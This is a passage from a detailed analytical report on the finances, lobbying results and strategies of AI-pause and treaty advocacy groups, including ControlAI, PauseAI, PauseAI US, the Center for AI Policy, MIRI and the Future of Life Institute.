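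There is no evidence that a financial interest has decided any particular grant. Moskovitz has donated or pledged most of his fortune to charity, and he is now financing almost half of an SFF round alongside Tallinn. A subtler bias is more plausible. Funders tend to hire people who share their outlook, and people who know and respect the staff of AI companies may sincerely prefer measures those companies can accept. Such a preference would be hard to distinguish from an honest judgement that a pause won't work.

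### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025 after about two years because it ran out of money. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and gave eight briefings, which reached more than 150 congressional staffers. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's proposed changes to their draft bills. One change gave a safety office more power, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. A former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much effect the work had.

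CAIP made mistakes that could have put off any funder. It hired too quickly, gave some people jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and its managers then had to restructure the team. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding team members left early. One departing team member had become more pessimistic about passing significant legislation in the next few years. People who knew the funding world told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general hostility to advocacy, and he came to give the problems more weight.

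The former employee still thought funders had set the bar too high. CAIP's executive director had estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, but the former employee thought five to one was more realistic. He also argued that the main funders employed four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy and favoured projects with quick, concrete results. A lobbying group may spend years building relationships before Congress takes up a relevant bill. Donors who had eagerly offered six-figure sums in 2024 mostly turned CAIP down in 2025, when it had a larger team to pay.

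Some evidence supports each explanation. Other advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, found large donors in the same period, so funders can't have rejected lobbying altogether. SFF had also funded CAIP more than once. But research groups make hiring mistakes too, and they have many more funders to turn to afterwards. The funders that refused CAIP don't appear to have explained their decisions publicly, so it is impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

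The former employee's best guess was that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million of roughly $800 million a year. He was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. He based this guess on public grants and a conversation with someone who knew the field, so it is weak evidence for an exact figure. For comparison, 2.5% of the $566 million in Manifund's list for 2025 would be $14 million.

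CAIP's failure to raise enough money is better evidence of how funders treat lobbying than of how they treat a pause, because CAIP mainly proposed evaluation-based governance. Its model law would have required developers to get a licence and let independent auditors evaluate their models, and would have given the government emergency powers. The 2.5% also includes groups that lobby for testing, transparency and whistleblower protection, so campaigns for a pause or a treaty received only part of it.

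## ControlAI and its plan for a $50 million yearly budget

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, probably spent about $3.6 million in 2025. By May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed its campaign statement, in which they call for binding regulation but not a ban. ControlAI now wants $50 million a year, which it thinks would give it roughly a 10% chance of achieving the ban.

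### What ControlAI spends

ControlAI does not state its yearly spending in its fundraising plan or in the summary of its 2025 results. In that summary, Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder and chief executive, mentions only "a small budget compared to the scale of the problem".

Official filings cover small parts of the total. In Germany's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister (2026), ControlAI's US arm reported receiving donations of €110,001 to €120,000 for February to December 2025, or about $127,000 to $138,000 at $1.15 to the euro. The money came from Secure Future Research, which is the registered name of ControlAI's British company according to ControlAI's *Privacy Policy*, so adding it to the British company's spending would count it twice. A disclosure to the US Senate (2024) shows that ControlAI paid a Washington lobbying firm $20,000 in early 2024. As examples of its work, the firm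 listed bills on deepfakes, a subject ControlAI has since dropped.

ControlAI's spending therefore has to be estimated from its staff numbers. It had 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, according to a post co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. A cost of $150,000 to $300,000 per person, including offices and travel, seems reasonable because GovAI and Forethought each spend about $300,000 per person and ControlAI's staff are mostly junior. On those assumptions, staff cost between $1.4 million and $4.5 million a year.

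ControlAI also spends money on advertising. Miotti and colleagues put its current reach at about 200 million views, some of them unpaid. Buying all of them at $9 per thousand, a typical price on YouTube, would have cost $1.8 million. Including staff costs, total spending was probably between $1.4 million and $6.3 million. The $3.6 million estimate assumes that ControlAI had 12 employees at $225,000 each and paid for half of the views.

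ControlAI can't easily raise money from the general public. Donors get no tax deduction in Britain or the United States, and ControlAI asks individuals for at least $100,000 because it isn't set up to receive smaller gifts.

### Results in Parliament

ControlAI began approaching British legislators in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. About three employees briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, 93 from Westminster (split almost equally between MPs and peers) and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

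About 48.5% of the legislators who had not already backed the campaign signed after a briefing. That is a high rate, but legislators who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, so at that rate briefings produced only about 78 signatures. The remaining signatories, more than a third of the total, probably signed by email or before a meeting began.

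The signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They ask only that Britain keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A legislator who wanted compulsory testing could sign without supporting a ban. The September letter from MPs and peers is much better evidence of support for prohibition because it backed Sobel's bill.

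This gap between ControlAI's goal and its request matters because critics have questioned its candour. One commenter in an online discussion accused its leaders of deception and "strategic conflation" over existential risk. Miotti asked for sources and listed public warnings about extinction that ControlAI's leaders and their colleagues had made since 2023. ControlAI's website and plan are explicit about both extinction and the ban, but its German paperwork is less so. Lobbyregister's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026) gives the US arm's aim as safety standards and oversight for advanced AI, with no mention of superintelligence or a prohibition. A short register entry is weak evidence of deception, but a German legislator would not learn from it what ControlAI ultimately wants.

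After the briefings, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, NC12, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

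The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May. Even if it became law, it would create an emergency power rather than a ban. That power would be useful only if a warning sign appeared while a shutdown could still work.

Recruitment may also have slowed. ControlAI gained more than 110 British supporters in the 14 months to the end of January 2026, or about eight a month. It added at most 15 over the next three months, or about five a month. It may already have reached the most receptive legislators, or its staff may have turned to debates and legislation, as Miotti said they would in 2026.

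### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The post by lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. Two of the eight are poor matches because their figures don't measure support among national legislators. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters.

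The table covers ControlAI and the other six. The monthly averages are calculated from the post's totals.

| Campaign | Supporters in legislatures | Duration | Average per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
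| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | 0.5–2, informal |
| Results UK (general advocacy charity) | Over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | 6–8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 3–5 |

ControlAI does well in this comparison, but its lead depends on what is counted. The People's Pledge recruited only MPs, at more than twice ControlAI's rate of about three a month (about 47 MPs in 16 months). For each employee working on Parliament, ControlAI gained 2.6 supporters a month, while Zero Hour gained between 1.9 and 3.7. The post's claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign is therefore doubtful.

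ControlAI, however, had a harder start than the People's Pledge and Zero Hour. Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found 61% public support for a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, according to the post, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

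The comparison has a disclosed conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, ControlAI commented on a draft, and some of the data came from ControlAI employees. Its authors published the comparison for open criticism to reduce the problem, but they still chose which campaigns to compare and judged how demanding each one's request was. They rated ControlAI's statement "high", although it only asks the government to keep an existing promise.

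Signatures are also only an early step towards a law. The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act. The People's Pledge contributed to constitutional change, and the paper acknowledges that it has been much more successful than ControlAI so far.

### What $50 million a year would pay for

ControlAI wants to repeat its British work on a much larger scale. Its plan would increase its spending roughly fourteenfold, and much of the new money would go to the United States:

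- About 18 full-time advocates would brief members of Congress, and officials responsible for national security and foreign affairs would also receive briefings.
- About six employees would approach state legislators in a few priority states.
- $16 million would buy advertising, with about six people to run the campaign.

Outside the United States, ControlAI would more than triple its British work and set up teams the size of its current British team in every other G7 country and at the EU's institutions. Another $5 million would pay for one or two advocates in each of many other countries, including most of the G20. The budget would also cover legal drafting, local supporter groups and a small team to contact journalists, academics and religious leaders.

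Miotti and colleagues think the 18 advocates could in principle meet every member of Congress within three to six months. ControlAI's record in Washington suggests that this is realistic only if meetings with congressional staff count. By their account, about one employee met 18 members and briefed more than 90 offices in five months. The Torchbearer post gives the same results but attributes them to 1.2 employees over nine months. At those rates, 18 advocates would need 8 to 18 months to meet all 535 members in person, but only two to four months to brief every office.

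The plan also assumes that new employees will do as well as the first ones. Miotti argues that they will probably do better, because they inherit a tested method and can point to existing supporters. His best evidence is Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year, and the work led to several parliamentary hearings. But the apparent slowdown in Britain is evidence against the idea that each signature makes the next one easier. Rapid hiring is also risky, as the Center for AI Policy found with a far smaller team.

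### Testing the advertising figures

Miotti and colleagues expect the advertising to produce about 2 billion views in the United States. They divide the full $16 million by YouTube's average price of $9 per thousand views, with a range of $3 to $23. But in a footnote, they assign only 60% of advertising spending to the United States. If the $16 million is the worldwide total, the American share is $9.6 million. If it is the American share alone, worldwide advertising would cost about $27 million, more than half of the budget.

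The table assumes the first reading and about 267 million American adults, the number implied by ControlAI's own figures.

| Price per 1,000 views | US views for $9.6 million | Average per adult | Average if ads reach only 10% of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | 417 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| $9 | 1.07 billion | 4 | 40 |
| $3 | 3.2 billion | 12 | 120 |

ControlAI believes people need to see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. At the average price, the money is therefore too little to teach the whole country even one message, but enough to teach several messages to a tenth of adults. Even at the highest price, that tenth could see two messages about eight times each.

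Reaching a tenth of adults would fall far short of the "pervasive" awareness that ControlAI considers necessary for a ban. ControlAI is confident of reaching every American only with a total budget of $500 million to $1 billion. At $50 million a year, it would depend on the people it reaches to talk to others and contact their legislators.

ControlAI's email list has about 180,000 subscribers, and around 2% of them act on a typical appeal. The plan would expand the list to 2 million within a year. If the response rate held, each appeal would produce about 40,000 messages, or roughly 90 for each district in the House of Representatives. If the rate fell almost tenfold, which ControlAI thinks is unlikely, each district would get about nine. Concentrating on a few swing states would make the messages more noticeable in either case. PauseAI, another campaign group, argues that briefings need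 public pressure behind them, and this part of the plan is ControlAI's main way of creating that pressure.

### The odds of a ban

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of success at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They admit that they produced these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", but they list the main conditions behind them:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
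2. The cautious versions of its estimates, such as the number of views per dollar, turn out to be right.
3. The approach works at $50 million a year, and ControlAI can keep raising that much if it needs more than a year.
4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that support a ban understand the danger well enough to take effective action.
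6. The United States, China and other major powers join and enforce the ban, or the countries behind it are strong enough to deter everyone else.

If success requires all six conditions, a 10% chance overall implies an average probability of about 68% per condition, assuming the earlier ones have been met. That seems plausible for the second condition but optimistic for the fourth and sixth. The plan concentrates on the G7 because those are the most powerful countries that ControlAI is confident it can influence democratically. China isn't in the G7, so the sixth condition depends largely on what other governments can persuade or force China to do.

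For someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, even a 1% chance of preventing extinction could justify spending $50 million a year. The estimates also imply that the first $50 million achieves more per dollar than later funding. It buys ten percentage points at $5 million each, while the next $450 million buys 20 points at $22.5 million each. A donor who accepts these guesses therefore has a better case for funding the smaller plan than the larger one.

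### Whether extinction risk has few opponents

ControlAI's hope of winning with so little money depends on having few opponents. American campaigns over abortion and marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because two sides were fighting. Miotti and colleagues argue that extinction is different because it would kill people of every party, income and country, and only a tiny minority would knowingly risk it to get superintelligence.

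Hardly anyone favours extinction, but people can oppose a ban for other reasons. They may think the risk is very small, or that developers can build superintelligence safely, and the authors acknowledge that some experts have ideas for doing so. Others may accept the risk in principle but fear that a ban would fail and leave a rival ahead. Companies, investors and defence ministries also have economic and military reasons to resist.

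Miotti says his estimate already allows for more lobbying by AI companies, whose political spending is growing quickly, and he doesn't expect ControlAI's own funding to change it much. In Britain, the lgonza post counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI was concentrating on ordinary MPs and peers at the time, so these numbers exaggerate the difference in overall access, but ministers would negotiate a treaty.

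A commenter asked what would happen if ControlAI's coalition succeeded and some of its members went on to ban other technologies. Miotti agreed that this would be bad, though better than extinction, and said it was one reason ControlAI talks only about superintelligence.

### Whether briefings could speed up a race

ControlAI wants officials to understand both that superintelligence would be extremely powerful and that nobody could control it. An official who accepted only the first point might see a decisive military advantage and ask for more funding to build it first, which would leave the world in more danger than if the official had never been briefed.

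ControlAI's plan answers this indirectly. Miotti and colleagues argue that countries share an interest in a ban as long as building superintelligence carries a significant risk of extinction. They also insist that people must be made aware of the risk of extinction specifically, because vague fears of AI can be "actively harmful" and lead to half-measures. An official who fully accepted their argument would have no reason to race to build superintelligence, since the winner would die too.

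ControlAI can't choose which half of its message an official believes. Nearly half of the British legislators it briefed signed a statement about extinction, which suggests that the warning often persuades them. But legislators don't run weapons programmes, and they risk little by signing. ControlAI also plans to brief more defence and intelligence officials, whose work inclines them to ask what an enemy might do with the same technology.

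The added danger is probably small in the United States, where AI companies have promoted the strategic value of their technology for years and the government already uses the word "superintelligence" in its policies. Many other countries know less about that value but cannot join a race because they have no frontier developer. The risk is greatest in countries that have the money and computing power to start a serious programme but have not yet decided to.

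## PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US both want an international pause on frontier AI development, but they are separate organisations with their own leaders and accounts. PauseAI, a federation of mostly volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, probably spends about $300,000 a year. PauseAI US spent about $249,000 in 2024. Their combined spending is less than a sixth of ControlAI's estimated spending. Both groups appeal first to voters, who they hope will push legislators to act, whereas ControlAI starts with legislators.

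### Two organisations with one name

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a group on the chat platform Discord. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, its legal entity is a Dutch foundation set up in February 2024, with charity status that lets it receive tax-deductible donations. Meindertsma chairs its unpaid board of three.

About twenty people shared the leadership of PauseAI until late 2025, when Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, became chief executive, with paid directors for organising and communications. PauseAI also hired several organisers for individual countries. National groups run their own campaigns but must follow a common charter, and PauseAI can withdraw their right to use its name.

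PauseAI US is separate from this federation and works with the other groups only informally. It is an American charity that raises its own money. Holly Elmore leads it, and it had three employees in mid-2026.

### PauseAI's income and spending

PauseAI has reported receiving about €715,000 by December 2025, or $822,000 at $1.15 to the euro. About 59% of it (€423,000) came from the Future of Life Institute, a much larger non-profit that also campaigns on AI risk. But in a June 2026 fundraising post, PauseAI put its total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000.

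The most likely explanation is that the first figure is income and the second is spending up to the end of 2025. PauseAI would then have started 2026 with at least $222,000. It expected its money to last until October, which implies spending of about $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, the amount it says it needs to survive. If the $600,000 includes the first half of 2026, as the post's wording suggests, PauseAI should have had enough left in June for almost nine months at that rate, but it expected the money to last only four. The foundation promised an annual report by the end of June 2026 for its first accounting period, February 2024 to December 2025, which should show how much it had spent by the end of 2025.

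PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, or $135,000 at $1.35 to the pound. PauseAI paid all of this until the end of June 2026, so PauseAI's own spending already includes it. After that, PauseAI UK had to raise its own money. Its director, Joseph Miller, reported raising about £5,000 soon after he began asking for donations.

An older PauseAI roadmap also lists an in-kind grant from Google, one of the companies PauseAI protests against. The grant was for $10,000 of advertising a month, or $120,000 a year if PauseAI used all of it.

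### The 2026 appeal

When PauseAI wrote that roadmap, it had about €90,000 in the bank and relied almost entirely on volunteers. Its most ambitious plan at the time was budgeted at €1.2 million. The June 2026 appeal set out three levels of yearly funding, the highest about two and a half times that amount.

| Yearly funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 (survival) | The existing executive team and two training conferences |
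| About $1 million (planned growth) | Directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two more regional organisers, and new groups in Asia |
| About $3.5 million (expansion) | Five regional organisers, senior public affairs staff, a content team, paid campaigns, and about ten times as much support for national groups |

Fournes wrote that he was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources could build a large, effective movement in under two years. This is a personal judgement, and he made it while asking for money.

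PauseAI seems to have survived its October deadline. In reply to a volunteer's question, Fournes said that a significant new donation should keep the organisation going for two more months, until about December. If the money ran out, volunteers would run PauseAI again. A shortage would affect the central team more than some national groups, such as the Australian one, which doesn't depend on PauseAI's money. Protests continued, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* described another PauseAI UK march, attended by hundreds of people, after the July attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether PauseAI has the money for 2027.

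### PauseAI US's accounts and work

On its 2024 tax return, PauseAI US reported revenue of $288,319 and spending of about $249,000. It listed five unpaid officers and board members and no executive pay, according to Lucidodata, a database of non-profit filings.

The $39,000 surplus may be misleading. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists a $100,000 grant from Manifold for Charity in 2024, intended to support PauseAI US through the first half of 2025. If the 2024 revenue includes that grant, the group spent about $61,000 more than it received from other sources. The latest return on Lucidodata is for 2024. American charities can postpone filing until mid-November of the following year, so the 2025 figures may not appear for some time.

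An employee described PauseAI US's top priority as getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. In April 2026 the group held its first national lobbying conference in Washington, where participants trained and then met with their own representatives' offices, as announced in its invitation, *PauseCon US*. They asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, and for public statements on extinction risk. They also supported the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill for government testing of advanced models, so even a pause group sometimes lobbies for evaluation. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes the meetings as promising but hard to evaluate.

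PauseAI US says it has prompted more than a thousand calls to representatives, about 500 of them against a federal attempt to override state AI laws. That attempt failed, but 500 calls is less than one for each member of Congress, so the calls probably contributed little to its failure. The group knows only about the calls that people report.

### Why PauseAI wants a movement

In its fundraising post, PauseAI describes a hypothetical member of the European Parliament (MEP) who gets an excellent briefing from ControlAI and believes it, but does nothing because acting would annoy an industry her government wants to attract and no voter has written to her about AI. PauseAI had met a similar case in February 2026, when MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

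If enough constituents write, attend meetings and remember the issue at elections, an MP can support a pause without standing alone. PauseAI thinks politicians care more about how many people write, and how persistently, than about how well they write. It recruits mainly through friends and colleagues, because people are more likely to take a public stand when someone they trust already has. Experienced organisers train new ones, so PauseAI can grow without hiring.

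According to PauseAI, an international pause also needs agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use treaty framework, and a way to turn a sudden crisis into political action. PauseAI leaves building expert agreement and drafting the treaty mostly to others, and focuses on organising the public and preparing for a crisis. Such a crisis may make a pause politically possible for only a short time, and PauseAI argues that a movement can use that time only if it already exists.

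A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, offered the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable as a counterexample, because the government imposed them without visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without organised voters. He argued more narrowly that a lasting international agreement would constrain both a powerful industry and governments that want an advantage, and that one administration can quickly reverse another's measures if they lacked public support. This is a better argument, because a government gives up much less by controlling exports of one company's models than by joining a treaty.

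### What happened when a crisis came

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply in August and September 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, they doubled to about 100 a week. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, they reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Fournes urged supporters to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and legislators. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, and Andy Burnham to host a summit.

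PauseAI could respond within days because it already had organisers, contacts and a clear demand. But a newer group, Irreplaceable, led the widest American protest that autumn. It launched in August and organised rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses on 20 October to call for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Irreplaceable's founders included climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights groups. Existing networks evidently help, but they don't have to be AI groups, so PauseAI is only partly right that the movement must exist beforehand.

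### London, Brussels and Paris

PauseAI called its London march of February 2026 the largest AI safety protest to date. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that about 300 people attended at its peak, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The other main organiser, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. In July, a San Francisco march organised by another group drew about 400 people, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

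The London crowd also included people with aims other than a pause. Pull the Plug focuses on present harms and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. PauseAI wrote that people with such concerns came to support a pause "of their own accord" during the discussion. One participant disputed this, saying that each table had only listed its worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. His account is more convincing because PauseAI has a strong interest in presenting the agreement as spontaneous.

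Miller estimates that PauseAI UK's protests double in size roughly every seven months. He has described two possible futures for the group, one with 10,000 dedicated volunteers and another with a march of a million people. A commenter on *One Year of PauseAI UK* calculated that, at that pace, growing from the current handful of volunteers to 10,000 would take about six years. At the same rate, a march of 300 would take almost seven years to reach a million. Miller's plan depends less on steady growth than on an AI catastrophe, which he expects would bring out a million people much sooner.

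The Brussels conference gave PauseAI some access to legislators, with eight members of the European Parliament (about 1% of the total) attending and panellists from four political families. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main negotiators, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice towards conditional limits on development above certain capability thresholds. PauseAI UK reported a more modest suggestion, that the code could cover how companies use models internally. Either change would be evaluation-based governance rather than a pause.

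In August 2025, more than 60 politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it gave AISI pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro a few months later. The letter may have helped, though the timing alone can't show that.

PauseAI France is the best evidence that a national group can support itself. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months. During a campaign on jobs, its supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. But a hundred members is about one for every six seats in the National Assembly, far too few for most deputies to notice. The German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, although briefing legislators is closer to ControlAI's method than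 to building a mass movement.

### Critics of PauseAI US

The commenter davekasten accused PauseAI of omitting its early ties with PauseAI US from its fundraising post. Others pointed out that the public will judge the two groups together as long as they share a name. This is a practical problem for PauseAI because its charter doesn't bind PauseAI US.

Much of the dispute is about Elmore's posts on X. She argues that working for an AI company is morally wrong. According to davekasten, she has also made cruel personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, including some who lobby Congress. An employee of PauseAI US replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise, and that confronting them has value. Another reader who looked through her posts agreed with the employee and was considering a donation. Neither of them addressed the complaint about personal attacks. Such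 attacks could make other advocates less willing to work with the group. PauseAI promised that Fournes would reply about the shared history when he returned from leave.

### Polarisation and drift

A large movement could attract people with very different grievances and become generally hostile to AI, or companies could steer it toward supporting rules that protect them from competitors. David, a founding director of PauseAI Australia, estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other problems. A British supporter complained that a PauseAI speaker at the London march had not mentioned extinction.

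PauseAI thinks a movement built around a simple demand for a pause is harder to divert than one with vague complaints. It also avoids party politics and can expel a national group that changes the message. These rules probably help, but PauseAI's own recruiting works against them. Its second international campaign of 2026 began with the threat to jobs because more people worry about that.

PauseAI also forbids civil disobedience and violence, so some activists who want stronger tactics turn to other groups. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter met a fellow supporter of civil resistance through PauseAI and helped to found another group, Stop AI. The ban protects PauseAI's events better than its reputation, since journalists and voters may not distinguish between the groups.

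### Whether its pressure can reach Washington and Beijing

CeSIA's commenter also asked why the Future of Life Institute had gained far more support for a similar statement, and suspected that people agree with a pause but don't want to be associated with PauseAI. Fournes attributed the difference to reach rather than reputation, but added that some prominent researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance to protect a middle position. He put ControlAI's budget at about ten times PauseAI's, which roughly fits the estimates used here. Money explains some of the difference in reach, but Bengio's caution suggests that reputation matters too.

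Another critic approved of PauseAI's strategy but had not donated, because he thought the United States and China matter most and PauseAI works in neither. He guessed, without data, that a treaty would be about three times as likely to succeed if it started with American rather than Australian policymakers. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China. Countries outside the rivalry could also propose a treaty without appearing to surrender. David originally put the chance of a treaty at about 15%. He has since raised his estimate, but it is still well below 50%.

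Smaller countries can propose a treaty, but they can't make the two main powers sign it. PauseAI has no organised groups in Asia, and its plan to start some depends on raising about $1 million a year. In the United States, the three employees of PauseAI US and their volunteers do the work.

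## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and newer treaty campaigns

Total spending on pause and treaty advocacy depends mainly on how much of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) budget is counted. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, but only an estimated $2.0 million to $12.6 million went directly to work on halting superintelligence. The high estimate is more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI spent together. MIRI, which spent about $7.1 million, is much easier to classify because nearly all of its work now supports an international halt.

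### MIRI's spending and staff

MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment research from 2000 until about 2022. Since then it has focused on warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, though it still does a little alignment research. In a December 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. This self-reported estimate is in line with earlier years. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, according to tax data in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each year from 2019.

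MIRI's middle projection for its 2026 spending was $8 million. This included about $3.2 million for outreach, which covers its communications team, $2.3 million for research, which covers most of its technical governance work, and $2.6 million for operations. The communications team had about seven full-time employees, counting Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI doesn't give a number for the governance team. If each researcher costs as much as each outreach employee, the research budget would pay for about seven people, including any who still work on alignment.

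The appeal, MIRI's first in six years, aimed for $6 million. MIRI raised just over $1.8 million and secured all of a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The $1.8 million can't include the match, because MIRI had to raise $1.6 million from other donors to get the full grant. The total was therefore about $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. With the $10 million MIRI expected to have in reserve, this would cover about 20 months of projected spending. That is less than the two years MIRI wanted, but its finances are far more secure than PauseAI's.

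MIRI spent much of the 2025 money promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and MIRI doesn't expect to profit from it. While asking for donations, MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It acknowledged that it didn't yet know how much the book would change what governments do.

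### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted an international agreement that is much more specific than most campaigns' demands. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that stopped work towards superintelligence. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill for a pause, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

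To check on one another, members would track advanced AI chips and move all but small clusters of them into facilities that inspectors could monitor. A limit on computing would weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, though research is much harder to check than chips in a facility.

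The team thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Training sets the billions of internal numbers that determine a modern model's behaviour. Nobody fully understands these numbers, so engineers can't fix the model by finding and correcting a faulty instruction. But a government could sign the treaty without accepting this argument, since it might want a halt for fear of misuse or a war over the technology.

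MIRI wants to turn the draft into smaller steps that politicians could take now, such as laws requiring chips that can report how they are used. Its researcher Aaron Scher has spoken to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. The team also took part in working groups for the EU's code of practice, which is evaluation-based governance, but this seems to have been a small part of its work. The annual total therefore includes all $7.1 million as advocacy, which slightly overstates the amount.

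### The Future of Life Institute and Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s own balance sheet gives a misleading impression of its wealth. Its audited *Financial Statements* show only $5.7 million in assets at the end of 2025. That year FLI received $45.2 million, almost all of its income, from the related Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from the grant programme Lightcone Commons. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, leads the foundation, and FLI's executive director sits on its board.

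The foundation's money comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave FLI a large amount of Shiba Inu tokens in 2021. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions that year, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. It lost about $214 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022, which would leave roughly $457 million. Buterin put the proceeds at around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*.

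FLI then gave most of the money away. Its grants to charities came to $372.7 million in 2022, according to Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, and probably included $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation. A filing summarised by Siviq shows that Lightcone had revenue of $163.3 million in 2022, which almost certainly came from FLI, although Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page in a database for grant seekers, dates the grant to 2025.

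It is uncertain how much Lightcone has left. It had $147.7 million at the end of 2022. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* gives a later, unexplained figure of $174.4 million, which is probably the foundation's assets. The same page lists a $21.05 million grant to FLI, which almost exactly matches FLI's contributions in 2024, so the $174.4 million may date from around the end of that year. Subtracting the $45.2 million that FLI received in 2025 leaves about $129 million, before investment returns and Lightcone's other grants. That would fund FLI at its 2025 level for almost three years.

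In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes part of the gift as an endowment that protects its independence. FLI accepts nothing from governments, large technology companies or AI developers. Buterin has no say in its decisions and no longer agrees with many of them. He objected that FLI had moved from a broad programme on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He had also expected it to raise only $10 million to $25 million from his tokens. The gift was unconditional, so his disagreement doesn't threaten FLI's budget.

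### How much FLI spends on halting superintelligence

FLI's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, and $26.7 million of the 2025 total was grants to other charities. The accounts don't list the recipients. Kindora reports that the 2024 recipients included universities; Encode, a youth advocacy group; the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI; and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. None of these campaigns mainly for a halt. FLI has also supported PauseAI, but that money is already included in PauseAI's spending.

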